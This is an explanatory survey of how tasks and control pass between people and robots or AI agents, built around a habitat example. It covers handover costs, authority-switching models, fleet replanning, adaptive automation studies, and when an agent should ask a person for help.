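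| Trigger | Example in the habitat | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A smoke alarm moves the battery inspection from the engineer to the robot | She had one cell left, or the emergency is one that nobody put on the list |
| Missed deadline | The downlink has not finished on time | The antenna has lost contact, so a new holder can't help |
| Measured performance | The engineer overlooks two warnings in ten minutes | The warnings were unusually hard to see, and two is a small sample |
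| Physiological signs | Her heart rate rises | She has just climbed a ladder |
| Model prediction | The program expects her to be overloaded at three o'clock | The model assumes a normal night's sleep, and she had four hours |

A deadline trigger is more useful if it fires while there is still time to hand the task over and finish it. If the downlink takes an hour, handing it over takes half an hour and contact ends at five o'clock, the program has to start the handover by half past three. Scheduling by earliest deadline doesn't replace this check, because it puts the downlink first whether or not the person or agent assigned to it can finish it.

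Triggers based on performance can reverse their own effect. The robot takes over part of the engineer's work, and her results improve. The program then classifies her as no longer needing help and gives the work back, and her results get worse again.

Physiological triggers are attractive because the engineer doesn't have to stop and report how she feels. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that heart and skin signals give some indication of stress. Brain recordings are so noisy and variable that researchers mainly use them to follow a person's general state.

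Even a fairly accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose the engineer is overloaded in 5% of the program's checks. The sensor detects 90% of these cases, but also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are correct. The program therefore has good reason to ask the engineer how she is getting on after an alarm, but an alarm alone is a poor reason to take her work away.

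The program can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second sign of overload before it acts. If the second sign is as accurate as the first and the two err independently, about 81% of alarms are real, but the program misses 19% of overloads instead of 10%. The errors may not be independent, since climbing a ladder raises both heart rate and breathing rate.

### The steps of a reallocation

Suppose the robot is two hours into the scrubber repair when its own battery starts to fail.

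1. **Detect the change.** The robot reports that it is losing charge faster than planned.
2. **Update durations and delay costs.** The repair needs three more hours. To continue, the robot would have to draw on power that the sample freezer needs.
3. **Find a new plan.** The engineer could finish the repair in the same three hours and do her own work later. After allowing for that delay, each hour she works in the robot's place saves 2 units of cost.
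4. **Count the cost of disruption.** The robot has to leave the equipment in a safe state, and the engineer has to put down her current job and find out which parts the robot has loosened. Together this costs 4 units.
5. **Announce the change.** The program tells the crew what will move and why, so that nobody plans around the old arrangement. Whether the engineer may refuse depends on her authority, which the costs don't settle.
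6. **Hand over.** The robot keeps the equipment safe until the engineer confirms that she has taken over.

The confirmation in step 6 matters because otherwise each could believe that the other had the repair.

The break-even point is the cost of the handover divided by the hourly saving. Here it is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 hours, so the program should switch only if more than two hours of work remain. With three hours left, switching saves 6 units and costs 4, for a gain of 2. With one hour left, it saves 2 and costs 4, so the robot should finish the job. The two hours the robot has already worked matter only if the engineer would have to repeat some of that work.

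If the engineer will have to give the repair back later, the two handovers subtract 8 units from the benefit, so she would need to keep the job for more than four hours to make the reassignment worthwhile. A scheduler that leaves out this overhead will reassign work too often. The overhead is easy to miss, and Lagomarsino and colleagues observe that earlier reviews of role allocation overlooked the overhead and uncertainties of communication between people and robots.

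### How a margin stops tasks from bouncing

Including the handover cost prevents many pointless switches, but it doesn't protect against bad estimates. Suppose the true cost of a repair is the same for the engineer and the robot, but an erratic sensor makes the engineer's estimated cost 5 units lower than the robot's at one reading and 5 units higher at the next. Each apparent saving is larger than the handover cost of 4, so the repair changes hands at every reading. After four readings, the handovers have added 16 units of cost without any saving on the repair.

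A margin is an extra amount the saving must exceed before the task moves. With a margin of 2, the program switches only if the apparent saving is more than 6, so the repair stays where it is. Engineers call this hysteresis. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping around 20.

With this margin, the program will also ignore a genuine saving of 5, which would have left the crew 1 unit better off. But each switch missed this way forgoes a net gain of at most 2 units, while each false switch wastes 4. A larger margin makes sense when estimates are poor or handovers take a lot of time or effort. The crew could instead require each holder to keep a task for a minimum time, but that rule would also delay a change in an emergency, when the saving is large enough to pass any reasonable margin.

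### A model of when control should change hands

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives switching points of this kind from a mathematical model called Flip-Team. In the model, a person and a machine take turns controlling the same system, such as a drone. At each step, either can act to change who has control, and both choose their actions to minimize the same total cost.

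The model needs four quantities:

- *D* is the person's advantage: how much lower the remaining cost would be if the person had control instead of the machine. It is negative when the machine would do better.
- *h* is the cost of the person's action to switch, such as the effort of turning attention to the controls.
- *a* is the cost of the machine's action to switch.
- *p* is the probability that the person's attempt to take control succeeds when the machine hasn't asked to give it up.

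Banik and Hovakimyan call *p* the person's override propensity. It combines the effects of attention, trust and workload without modelling any separately. When the machine has control, three options are worth considering.

| Action | Expected cost compared with leaving the machine in control |
|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 |
| Only the person acts (override) | *h* − *p* × *D* |
| Both act (agreed handover) | *h* + *a* − *D* |

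An override carries a penalty *h* whether or not it succeeds, but brings the advantage *D* only with probability *p*, so it is better than doing nothing when *D* is greater than *h* ÷ *p*. An agreed handover always succeeds but carries a larger penalty, *h* + *a*. It is better than doing nothing when *D* is greater than *h* + *a*, and better than an override when *D* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *p*).

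In their test, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. Every cost is also multiplied by the squared distance from the target state, which doesn't affect the comparison. If the person is alert and *p* is 0.7, the person should override once *D* passes 0.43, and the person and the agent should arrange a handover once *D* passes 0.67. If *p* is 0.4, an override is never the best option, and an agreed handover becomes worthwhile at 0.5. An override can be the best option only when *p* is above *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. Below that value, a designer shouldn't rely on the person to step in unprompted.

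When *p* is small, the printed theorem sets a lower threshold for an agreed handover, *a* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 0.33 when *p* is 0.4. That conflicts with the costs in the same paper. If the person's advantage is 0.4, it exceeds the threshold, but an agreed handover costs 0.5 to save 0.4, so leaving the machine in control would be better.

When the person has control, it passes to the machine only if both act. Banik and Hovakimyan assume this rule to reflect the person's higher authority; they don't derive it from the calculation. An agreed handover to the machine is worthwhile when the machine's advantage exceeds *h* + *a*, or 0.5. With an alert person, control therefore passes to the person when the person is better by 0.43, and back to the machine when the machine is better by 0.5. Between those points, whoever has control keeps it, which gives the system a margin that no one has to choose.

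The machine can't force the person to take control. If it requests a handover and the person doesn't respond, the machine stays in control, which matters when it reaches its limits.

Both sides agree easily in this model because they minimise the same cost function. The engineer and the scheduling program might disagree about how much a spoiled sample matters, but Flip-Team cannot represent that disagreement.

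Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height from 1,000 random starting states. A second control program stood in for the person, correcting errors faster but at a higher cost.

| Rule | Total cost | Average switches | Time under the person's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
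| Person takes over when the error is above a set level | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | **40.5** | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost is 6% lower than when the person is always in control and 11% lower than when the machine is. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. The simple error rule did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switching, but that rule switched about half as often as theirs, so bad timing seems a more likely explanation.

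Each run lasts three seconds, divided into 30 steps. A real person would struggle to take control and give it back in that time, so the test shows that the mathematics works under its own assumptions but is little evidence about how people would behave. Flip-Team was also given *p* in advance. In practice, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* as the share of occasions on which the person overrode the machine when it had control and hadn't requested a handover. This would underrate an attentive engineer who watches a reliable robot and rightly leaves it alone.

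### Reorganising a whole fleet

A change in a large fleet can affect dozens of assignments at once, whereas Flip-Team moves control of one system between two holders. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets one operator supervise many robots working in teams. The operator can add or cancel missions, change their deadlines or priorities, or send particular robots to them. The software divides the missions into tasks, decides how many teams to form and gives each team a sequence of tasks. The robots in each team then divide the smaller jobs, such as individual deliveries, among themselves.

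HECTOR makes a new plan when the teams have finished more than half of the planned tasks, when the operator adds or changes a mission, or when a team can't carry out its part. Tasks that haven't started can move to another team, but a team already working on a task finishes it.

In the main simulation, 80 robots completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 smaller jobs, in about 180 seconds. HECTOR, the planning software, replanned 12 times, taking 0.36 seconds on average. Fifteen seconds in, the operator raised the priority of a surveillance task whose team was busy with another task. HECTOR let that team continue and formed a new one for the surveillance task. Later, the operator raised the priority of one task while sending ten robots to another, which left too few robots of the right type for the first. HECTOR displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests,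 and the operator chose the priority change.

HECTOR never interrupts a running task, however much switching would help. This does little harm when tasks last less than a minute. In the habitat, however, a robot with four hours of survey left would finish the survey before attending to the scrubber. A crew with long tasks would do better to define points at which the robot can safely stop, and apply the break-even test there.

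Wang and colleagues also tested how far ahead the software should plan.

| Version | Average response time | Average planning time | Longest planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one task per team | 115.6 s | 0.31 s | 0.56 s |
| Six tasks at a time across the fleet | **34.6 s** | 0.46 s | 0.76 s |
| All known tasks | 77.1 s | 53.4 s | 415.8 s |

Planning everything took far longer, and new missions could overturn the later parts of the plan. Wang and colleagues warn that very long plans can make assignments oscillate for this reason. But replanning too rarely can slow responses. When the robots had to finish six tasks instead of two before the next plan, total planning time fell from 9.3 to 3.5 seconds, but the average response time rose by about 40%.

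All of these results come from simulation, and Wang and colleagues report no trial with physical robots. In their second, more realistic simulation, which used the common robotics framework ROS, 12 drones on disaster relief completed all 10 tasks. An operator issued requests during the simulations, but the published measures cover the robots and the planning time, not how well a person can follow a fleet that reorganises itself about every fifteen seconds. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how faster replanning affects an operator's performance and workload, and HECTOR needs a similar test.

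### Experiments with people

The most direct comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation involved 36 people running a simulated industrial process. They trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in loud noise. For one group the automation changed after certain events, for another it changed according to measured performance, and the third group changed it themselves. None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance, but with an average of 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The people who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

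*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared an autopilot that the pilot switches on with an AI system that recommends taking over and lets the pilot accept or reject the recommendation. Participants flew simulated missions that included attacking ground targets and refuelling in the air.

| Condition | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
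| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Pilot switches on the autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI system recommends taking over | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The recommending system looks best, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Each participant flew the three conditions in the order shown and then repeated them, so the recommending system came last in each round and may have benefited from practice. That system could also steer the aircraft to the next goal, while the autopilot handled only height and heading, so the conditions differed in more than who started the change. Paul and colleagues describe this as a pilot study and report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests.

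The evidence that changing the level of automation can help is stronger than the evidence for any particular trigger for changing it. Parasuraman (2009) compared manual control, constant automation and adaptive automation for people supervising several unmanned vehicles. The adaptive version responded when a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Both kinds of automation improved accuracy and awareness and reduced workload, but the adaptive version improved accuracy and reduced workload more.

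A later experiment with simulated unmanned aircraft tested whether the benefit came from tying changes in automation to performance. The automation changed with performance for one group and on a timetable for the other. The two groups performed about equally well, although the automation changed more often in the performance-based group. If each change takes attention, a timetable might be the better choice. But in an experiment on a tracking task, people with adaptive help made smaller errors and reported less workload than a "yoked" group, whose changes followed another person's record instead of their own.

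Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, separated how much the computer does when it has the work from how long it has the work. Participants controlled a changing process while monitoring a second task. The computer provided low, intermediate or high automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and these combinations were compared with fully manual and fully automatic control. The schedule was part of the experimental design, so the study didn't compare adaptive with adaptable automation. The abstract of *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the number of participants as 30.

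Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels made people more aware of what was happening, but didn't improve their performance or reduce their workload. Keeping track of the computer may have taken as much effort as its help saved. But when the computer had the main task for longer, participants had more attention free and monitored the second task better, so keeping track of the computer didn't always cancel out the benefit of its help. Johnson cites the experiment as evidence that intermediate levels improved performance, which goes further than Kaber and Endsley's own summary.

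The level that worked best overall was not the best one when the computer had the work for the longest time, so a designer can't expect to get both benefits by choosing the level and the schedule separately.

*Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation* suggests caution about long automated periods. The experiment tested three cycle lengths at three levels of difficulty. As the cycles grew longer, people became less accurate at a tracking task, but their fuel management and monitoring didn't change. Tracking requires constant small corrections, so people may lose their feel for it during a long break. If so, the engineer could leave routine monitoring to the robot for an afternoon, but should take more frequent turns at any job she may suddenly have to do by hand.

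## When should an agent ask a person, and whose question comes first?

An agent that runs into difficulty can sometimes carry on after a person answers a single question, without handing over the whole task. The answer may prevent a wrong choice, but asking takes someone's attention, and the work may have to wait for the reply. Mirsky and colleagues note that passing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. If the scheduling program wakes the engineer at three in the morning to approve a valve setting, she may say yes without checking it.

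### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early rule for when to ask, used in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or opened the calendar and filled in the details for her to correct.

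The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the probability that the person wants the action, the expected utility of each option is

*p* × (utility if she wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if she doesn't).

Suppose the scientist in the habitat opens a message from Earth about a sample, and the scheduling program could book the microscope for her. The outcomes have these utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

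| | She wants the booking | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Book the microscope | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Asking is the second-best of the three options in both columns, so it suits a program that is unsure. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/3. Asking and booking are equally good when *p* = 7/9. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and book the microscope when it is above 78%. If the program cannot ask, it should book when *p* is above 56%.

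The thresholds depend on the person's situation. If the scientist is concentrating on other work, an unwanted booking bothers her more, so the program should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, a missing booking matters more, so the threshold for acting falls. Questions are also more disruptive when she is busy. In this example, if both utilities for asking drop by more than 0.2, asking is never the best option, and the program should do nothing until it is 56% sure she wants the booking, then make it.

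An agent can make an interruption less disruptive by choosing a better moment. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar, found that they took longer with longer messages, and had LookOut delay its offers accordingly. An agent can also do only part of a task when it is unsure. When LookOut could not identify a date, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing a day, which was useful even if the user had to finish the job.

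If the user ignored its question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is reasonable when the question is about an appointment, but it would be a poor response if the question were about a scrubber or anything that other people are waiting for.

### When nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe encountering this problem in their own research group at the University of Southern California. The group used a team of software assistants called Electric Elves for more than six months. Each person had an assistant, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

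In the first version, Friday learned from its user's answers what to do, and which decisions to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited to hear whether its user was coming. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Performance improved, but once the system was running day and night it made some memorable mistakes:

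- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A time limit stops an agent from waiting forever, but if the user doesn't answer, the agent is no better at making the decision than it was before it asked. Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans before it asks. The agent can hand the decision to someone, wait for a set time, change the team's plans to allow more time, and take the decision back. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to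 the agent, and D is a change of plan such as a postponement. H(5)A means that the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself.

Suppose the robot must choose which of two valves to close before the crew can start a joint job. The engineer's decision is worth 100 and the robot's is worth 60, because the robot is more likely to choose wrongly. In each five-minute period, there is a 50% chance that the engineer replies, and any reply comes at the end of the period. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 10 in the first period and by 30 in each later period, because the rest of the crew is idle by then. The robot can postpone the job, which reduces the value by 10 but prevents any loss from the next five minutes of waiting.

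| What the robot does | Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | A | 60 |
| Asks and waits for as long as it takes | H | 60 |
| Asks, and decides after five minutes | H(5)A | 70 |
| Asks, and decides after ten minutes | H(10)A | 65 |
| Asks, postpones the job after five minutes, and decides after ten | H(5)DH(5)A | **75** |

With H(5)A, for example, the result is 100 − 10 = 90 if the engineer replies in time and 60 − 10 = 50 if she doesn't, for an average of 70. Waiting indefinitely is no better here than never asking, even though her decision is much better than the robot's.

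On these figures, the robot should postpone again if it still has no reply after ten minutes, and again after that, because each postponement appears to carry the same penalty of 10. But the crew would probably mind the sixth postponement more than the first. The Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues argue that an agent should look ahead, because one longer postponement can carry a smaller total penalty than a series of short ones.

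Their full model replaces the fixed chances in this example with functions of time. It accounts for how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to respond, how the penalty for waiting grows, and what penalties a change of plan adds and removes. Friday then used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions with uncertain results, to choose a strategy. In experiments, agents left more decisions to people when postponing carried a moderate penalty, and made more decisions alone when the penalty was very small or very large. The result for large penalties is easy to understand, because an agent that can't reasonably postpone has less reason to ask someone who may be slow to answer.

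Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made many thousands of decisions over several months and that these were consistently sensible. They were judging their own system, used by their own group, so this is weaker evidence than a trial with outsiders. Some users still wanted more influence over when the system consulted them, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves, regardless of the calculation's result.

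### One person and several agents

Friday considered the colleagues waiting for a decision, but not the other agents that might need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this competition for attention. Its running example is a purchasing manager whose agents each handle one order.

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact that it needs to finish, such as the longest delivery time the manager would accept. The fact may be in old records. The task may also include work that doesn't depend on the fact, such as adding up each supplier's costs. In each time period, an agent can search the records or do one unit of this other work. It can also send the person a question, which stays open until she answers or the agent finds the fact and withdraws the question. The person is free in each period with probability *a*, and when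 she is free she answers at most one question.

A central controller tries to keep the expected total of four costs as low as possible:

- *w*, a task's delay cost per period
- *c*, the cost of a search
- *κ*, the cost of interrupting the person with a question
- *η*, the cost of the time she takes to answer it

Being interrupted and having to answer are separate burdens, because the agent may withdraw a question after the person has noticed it. She has then lost her train of thought but spent no time answering.

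Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to about 21% after one failure and about 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs to track only how many searches have failed. It searches until that number reaches a threshold, then asks the person. In their example, each period of delay and each answer carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is free half the time. With the search probabilities above, the threshold depends on the penalty for an interruption.

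| Cost of interrupting the person | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should keep searching while the person is away if

(chance that the next search succeeds) × (*η* + *w* ÷ *a*) > *c*.

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which is the cost of an answer plus the expected delay until the person is free. Here that is 1 + 1 ÷ 0.5 = 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%. The agent therefore stops searching after five failures. The interruption cost doesn't affect this limit because the agent has already interrupted the person. If an interruption costs 60, an agent that hasn't yet asked should keep searching after the fifth failure.

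### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more need to ask a person when it has other work to do, even though it can keep busy while it looks for the answer. In one example, each period of delay, interruption and answer carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is free half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact the agent needs is in the records, and one search is enough to find out whether it is there.

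| Expected total cost | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

Suppose the robot needs to know which spare filter the engineer wants. If it has nothing else to do, it should search the maintenance log first. If it still has to lay out its tools, it should ask her first, because it can lay them out while she replies, whereas a search would delay that work by a period. If she isn't free, it searches the log and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. With a 50% chance that she is free and a 50% chance that the log has the answer, the chance that she has to answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, compared with 50% when the robot has nothing else to do.

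The difference in cost is small, and with these figures the reversal happens only if the records have between a 42% and 52.5% chance of containing the fact. The effect on the number of answers is more general. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

If asking a question meant giving up the search, the robot with tools to lay out would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Being able to withdraw the question lowers the cost to 3.55 but makes it more likely that the engineer has to answer. A crew that judged its robots by how seldom they ask would therefore sometimes prefer the higher-cost arrangement.

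### Whose question comes first

When every open question has to go to the person and no other work remains, she should first answer the one whose delay does the most harm. This is Smith's rule for jobs of equal length. The order is harder to choose when some agents may find their own answers.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the person is always available and the agents have no other work. One search is enough to show whether a fact is in the records. A search costs 0.01, and a question that the person answers costs a total of 0.10.

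| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, the total penalty for the first period is 5.11, made up of 4 + 1 for delay, 0.10 for one answer and 0.01 for a search by the other agent.

- **A first:** B's search fails nine times in ten, and B then needs another period and an answer, at a cost of 1.10. The total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = **6.100**.
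- **B first:** A's search fails one time in four, and A then costs another 4.10. The total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135.

The person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, the first period costs 5.61, because C adds 0.5 in delay.

- **A first:** there is a 10% chance that only C is left, at a cost of 0.60, and a 90% chance that B and C are both left, at a cost of 2.20. The total is 5.61 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 2.20 = 7.650.
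- **B first:** there is a 75% chance that only C is left, and a 25% chance that A and C are both left, at a cost of 5.20. The total is 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = **7.360**.

Now the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. (Answering C first is worse than either, at 7.860.)

The reversal comes from C's place in the queue. C always needs the person, and it has to wait an extra period if another question is still open after the first round. If she answers A first, B is still open 90% of the time, so C loses an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the extra wait. If she answers B first, A is still open only 25% of the time, and C's average loss is 0.125. Answering B first therefore reduces C's average loss by 0.325, which is more than the 0.035 advantage of answering A first without C.

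This means that no priority score can always give the right order, even one that accounts for how often the person is free. A would need a higher score than B when only those two are waiting, but a lower score than B when C is waiting too.

The proof shows that every such score is sometimes wrong, but not that scores are usually bad. In this example, always putting A ahead of B would raise the cost about 4% above the minimum when C is present, and always putting B ahead would raise it less than 1% when C is absent. Wang and colleagues also found that approximate scores can be useful, including ones that respond to the demand for the person's attention.

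### Putting a price on attention

The best order can be calculated by comparing every possible course of events, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first works out exactly what each task would cost if its agent had a person to itself. Then it works out what each pair of tasks would cost if they shared one person. The difference is the price of shared attention for that pair:

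price for *i* and *j* = cost of the pair − cost of *i* alone − cost of *j* alone.

Suppose two agents can do nothing until a person answers their questions. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other, and the person is free half the time. She should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2.

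The policy estimates the future cost of a whole list by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when no more than two tasks still lack a fact. In the example with A, B and C, any answer leaves at most two such tasks, so the policy compares the three possible first answers correctly.

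Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial cases, each with three or four tasks, few enough for a computer to find the optimum.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | **0.07%** | 1.87% | |
| Same method without the pair prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Never search; most urgent question first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
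| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Never search; questions in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The second row shows that pair prices account for little of the 18 to 31% savings over the simple rules. An agent that considers only its own task when choosing between searching and asking is within 1.24% of the optimum on average. The prices matter more as the queue grows. In simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, mainly because agents searched more and left the person free for others.

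The policy's expected cost is also guaranteed to be at most twice the optimum when no further search can succeed, so that every missing fact has to come from the person. In 180 such cases, it was never more than 6% above the optimum. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues offer a test for individual cases, but running it takes about as much computation as finding the optimum.

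They then gave purchasing tasks to language-model agents, with a script in place of the manager. The agents had to find a delivery limit in a set of documents, some of them outdated or irrelevant, and made no errors. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the same method without pair prices. That figure is very uncertain because each setting had only ten batches of tasks. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the pair prices made no difference because every agent asked.

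### What the model leaves out

In the model, a person's answers and an agent's successful searches are always correct. An agent never acts on a guess, so asking can save time but can't prevent a mistake. Horvitz's rule allows for an agent acting wrongly, but assumes nobody else is waiting for the person. A robot with a question about a valve would often risk a mistake while others were also waiting for the person. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the option of guessing and redoing the work if the guess is wrong.

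The controller also has to know how often the person is free, how likely the fact is to be in the records, and how good the searches are. On a set of four-task cases, wrong values for these raised the average gap to the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the worst case was about 10% above the optimum. When the controller underestimated how often the person was free, it did worse than the version without pair prices because it set too high a value on her attention.

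The model assumes that whether the person is free in one period doesn't depend on whether she was free in the period before, which fits a habitat poorly. An engineer who is asleep at two o'clock will probably still be asleep at three, and after breakfast she may answer five questions in a row, so the agents would do better to have their questions ready by then. The model also applies the same penalty for interrupting her at any time, whereas Horvitz let it depend on what the person was doing.

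### Robots that learn when to ask

Agents may be able to learn some of these quantities from experience. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to decide when to call its supervisor while exploring difficult ground. Many robots use a fixed rule instead. The fixed rule in this study triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

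A fixed rule of this kind detects trouble, but not whether a person could help. The learned policy used records from 134 simulated missions, and during training it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. Training rewarded new ground explored and alerts that led to useful help, and penalized alerts the robot turned out not to need. The trained robot asked for help mostly when it was unlikely to recover alone, and more often when help was likely to be useful.

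Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, in random order. They could guide it by placing points on a map. They also had to check photographs of objects it had detected, so every alert competed with other work for their attention.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | **678 m²** |
| Alerts | | 17.0 | **10.7** |
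| Alerts followed by help and progress | | 47% | **63%** |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | **39.5** |

With the learned policy, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other sessions, and participants reported significantly less workload. The differences in the number and success of alerts only just reached statistical significance. Recovery time, trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of alerts did not differ significantly.

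Workload was highest when the robot never interrupted. Participants said alerts saved them from watching the robot continuously, especially when they were busy with the photographs. So how much an interruption burdens someone depends on what they would otherwise be doing. If a scheduler treats every alert as a loss, people may have to keep checking for problems themselves, which also takes attention.

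The sample was small and mostly inexperienced, and the task was always exploration. An alert counted as successful if the robot made progress after the person helped, even if it would have freed itself. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help, and found that help added an average of 7.7 m² of explored ground. They compared the learned policy with more sophisticated alternatives only in simulation, where the simulated people answered immediately.

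Each participant supervised one robot, so no two robots needed help at the same time. With three robots, a policy based only on whether help would be useful to the robot asking could still lead all three to ask the supervisor good questions at once.

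## What happens when agents, or the crew itself, control the schedule?

An agent that asks for help leaves at least one decision to a person. An agent could instead take over the planning and tell people what to do, or the crew could plan everything itself. Researchers at MIT had a robot plan the assembly of a Lego model, and NASA had crews in a simulated spacecraft plan their own days.

### A robot that assigns the work

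The Lego experiment comes from Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014), *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. A longer paper with the same title (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) adds a second experiment but reports the same 24 participants, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

The participants, aged 20 to 42, came from around a university campus. Each worked in a team of three with a wheeled robot and a human assistant from the laboratory. The team had eight kits of Lego parts. Fetching and inspecting a kit was one job and building it was another, which made 16 jobs in all. The participant and the assistant could do either job, but the robot could only fetch, and took two minutes per kit.

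Several rules made the planning harder. All three team members could fetch kits, but there were only two inspection stations, each with room for one worker. The team had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and had to finish one particular kit before fetching another.

After a training round, each participant worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied between participants. In one, she wrote down who would do each job. In another, she chose only her own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned every job. It used a scheduling program called Tercio, which looked for an assignment that spread the work evenly, then put the jobs in a workable order. Tercio repeated this 25 times and kept the best schedule.

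| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | **550 s** |

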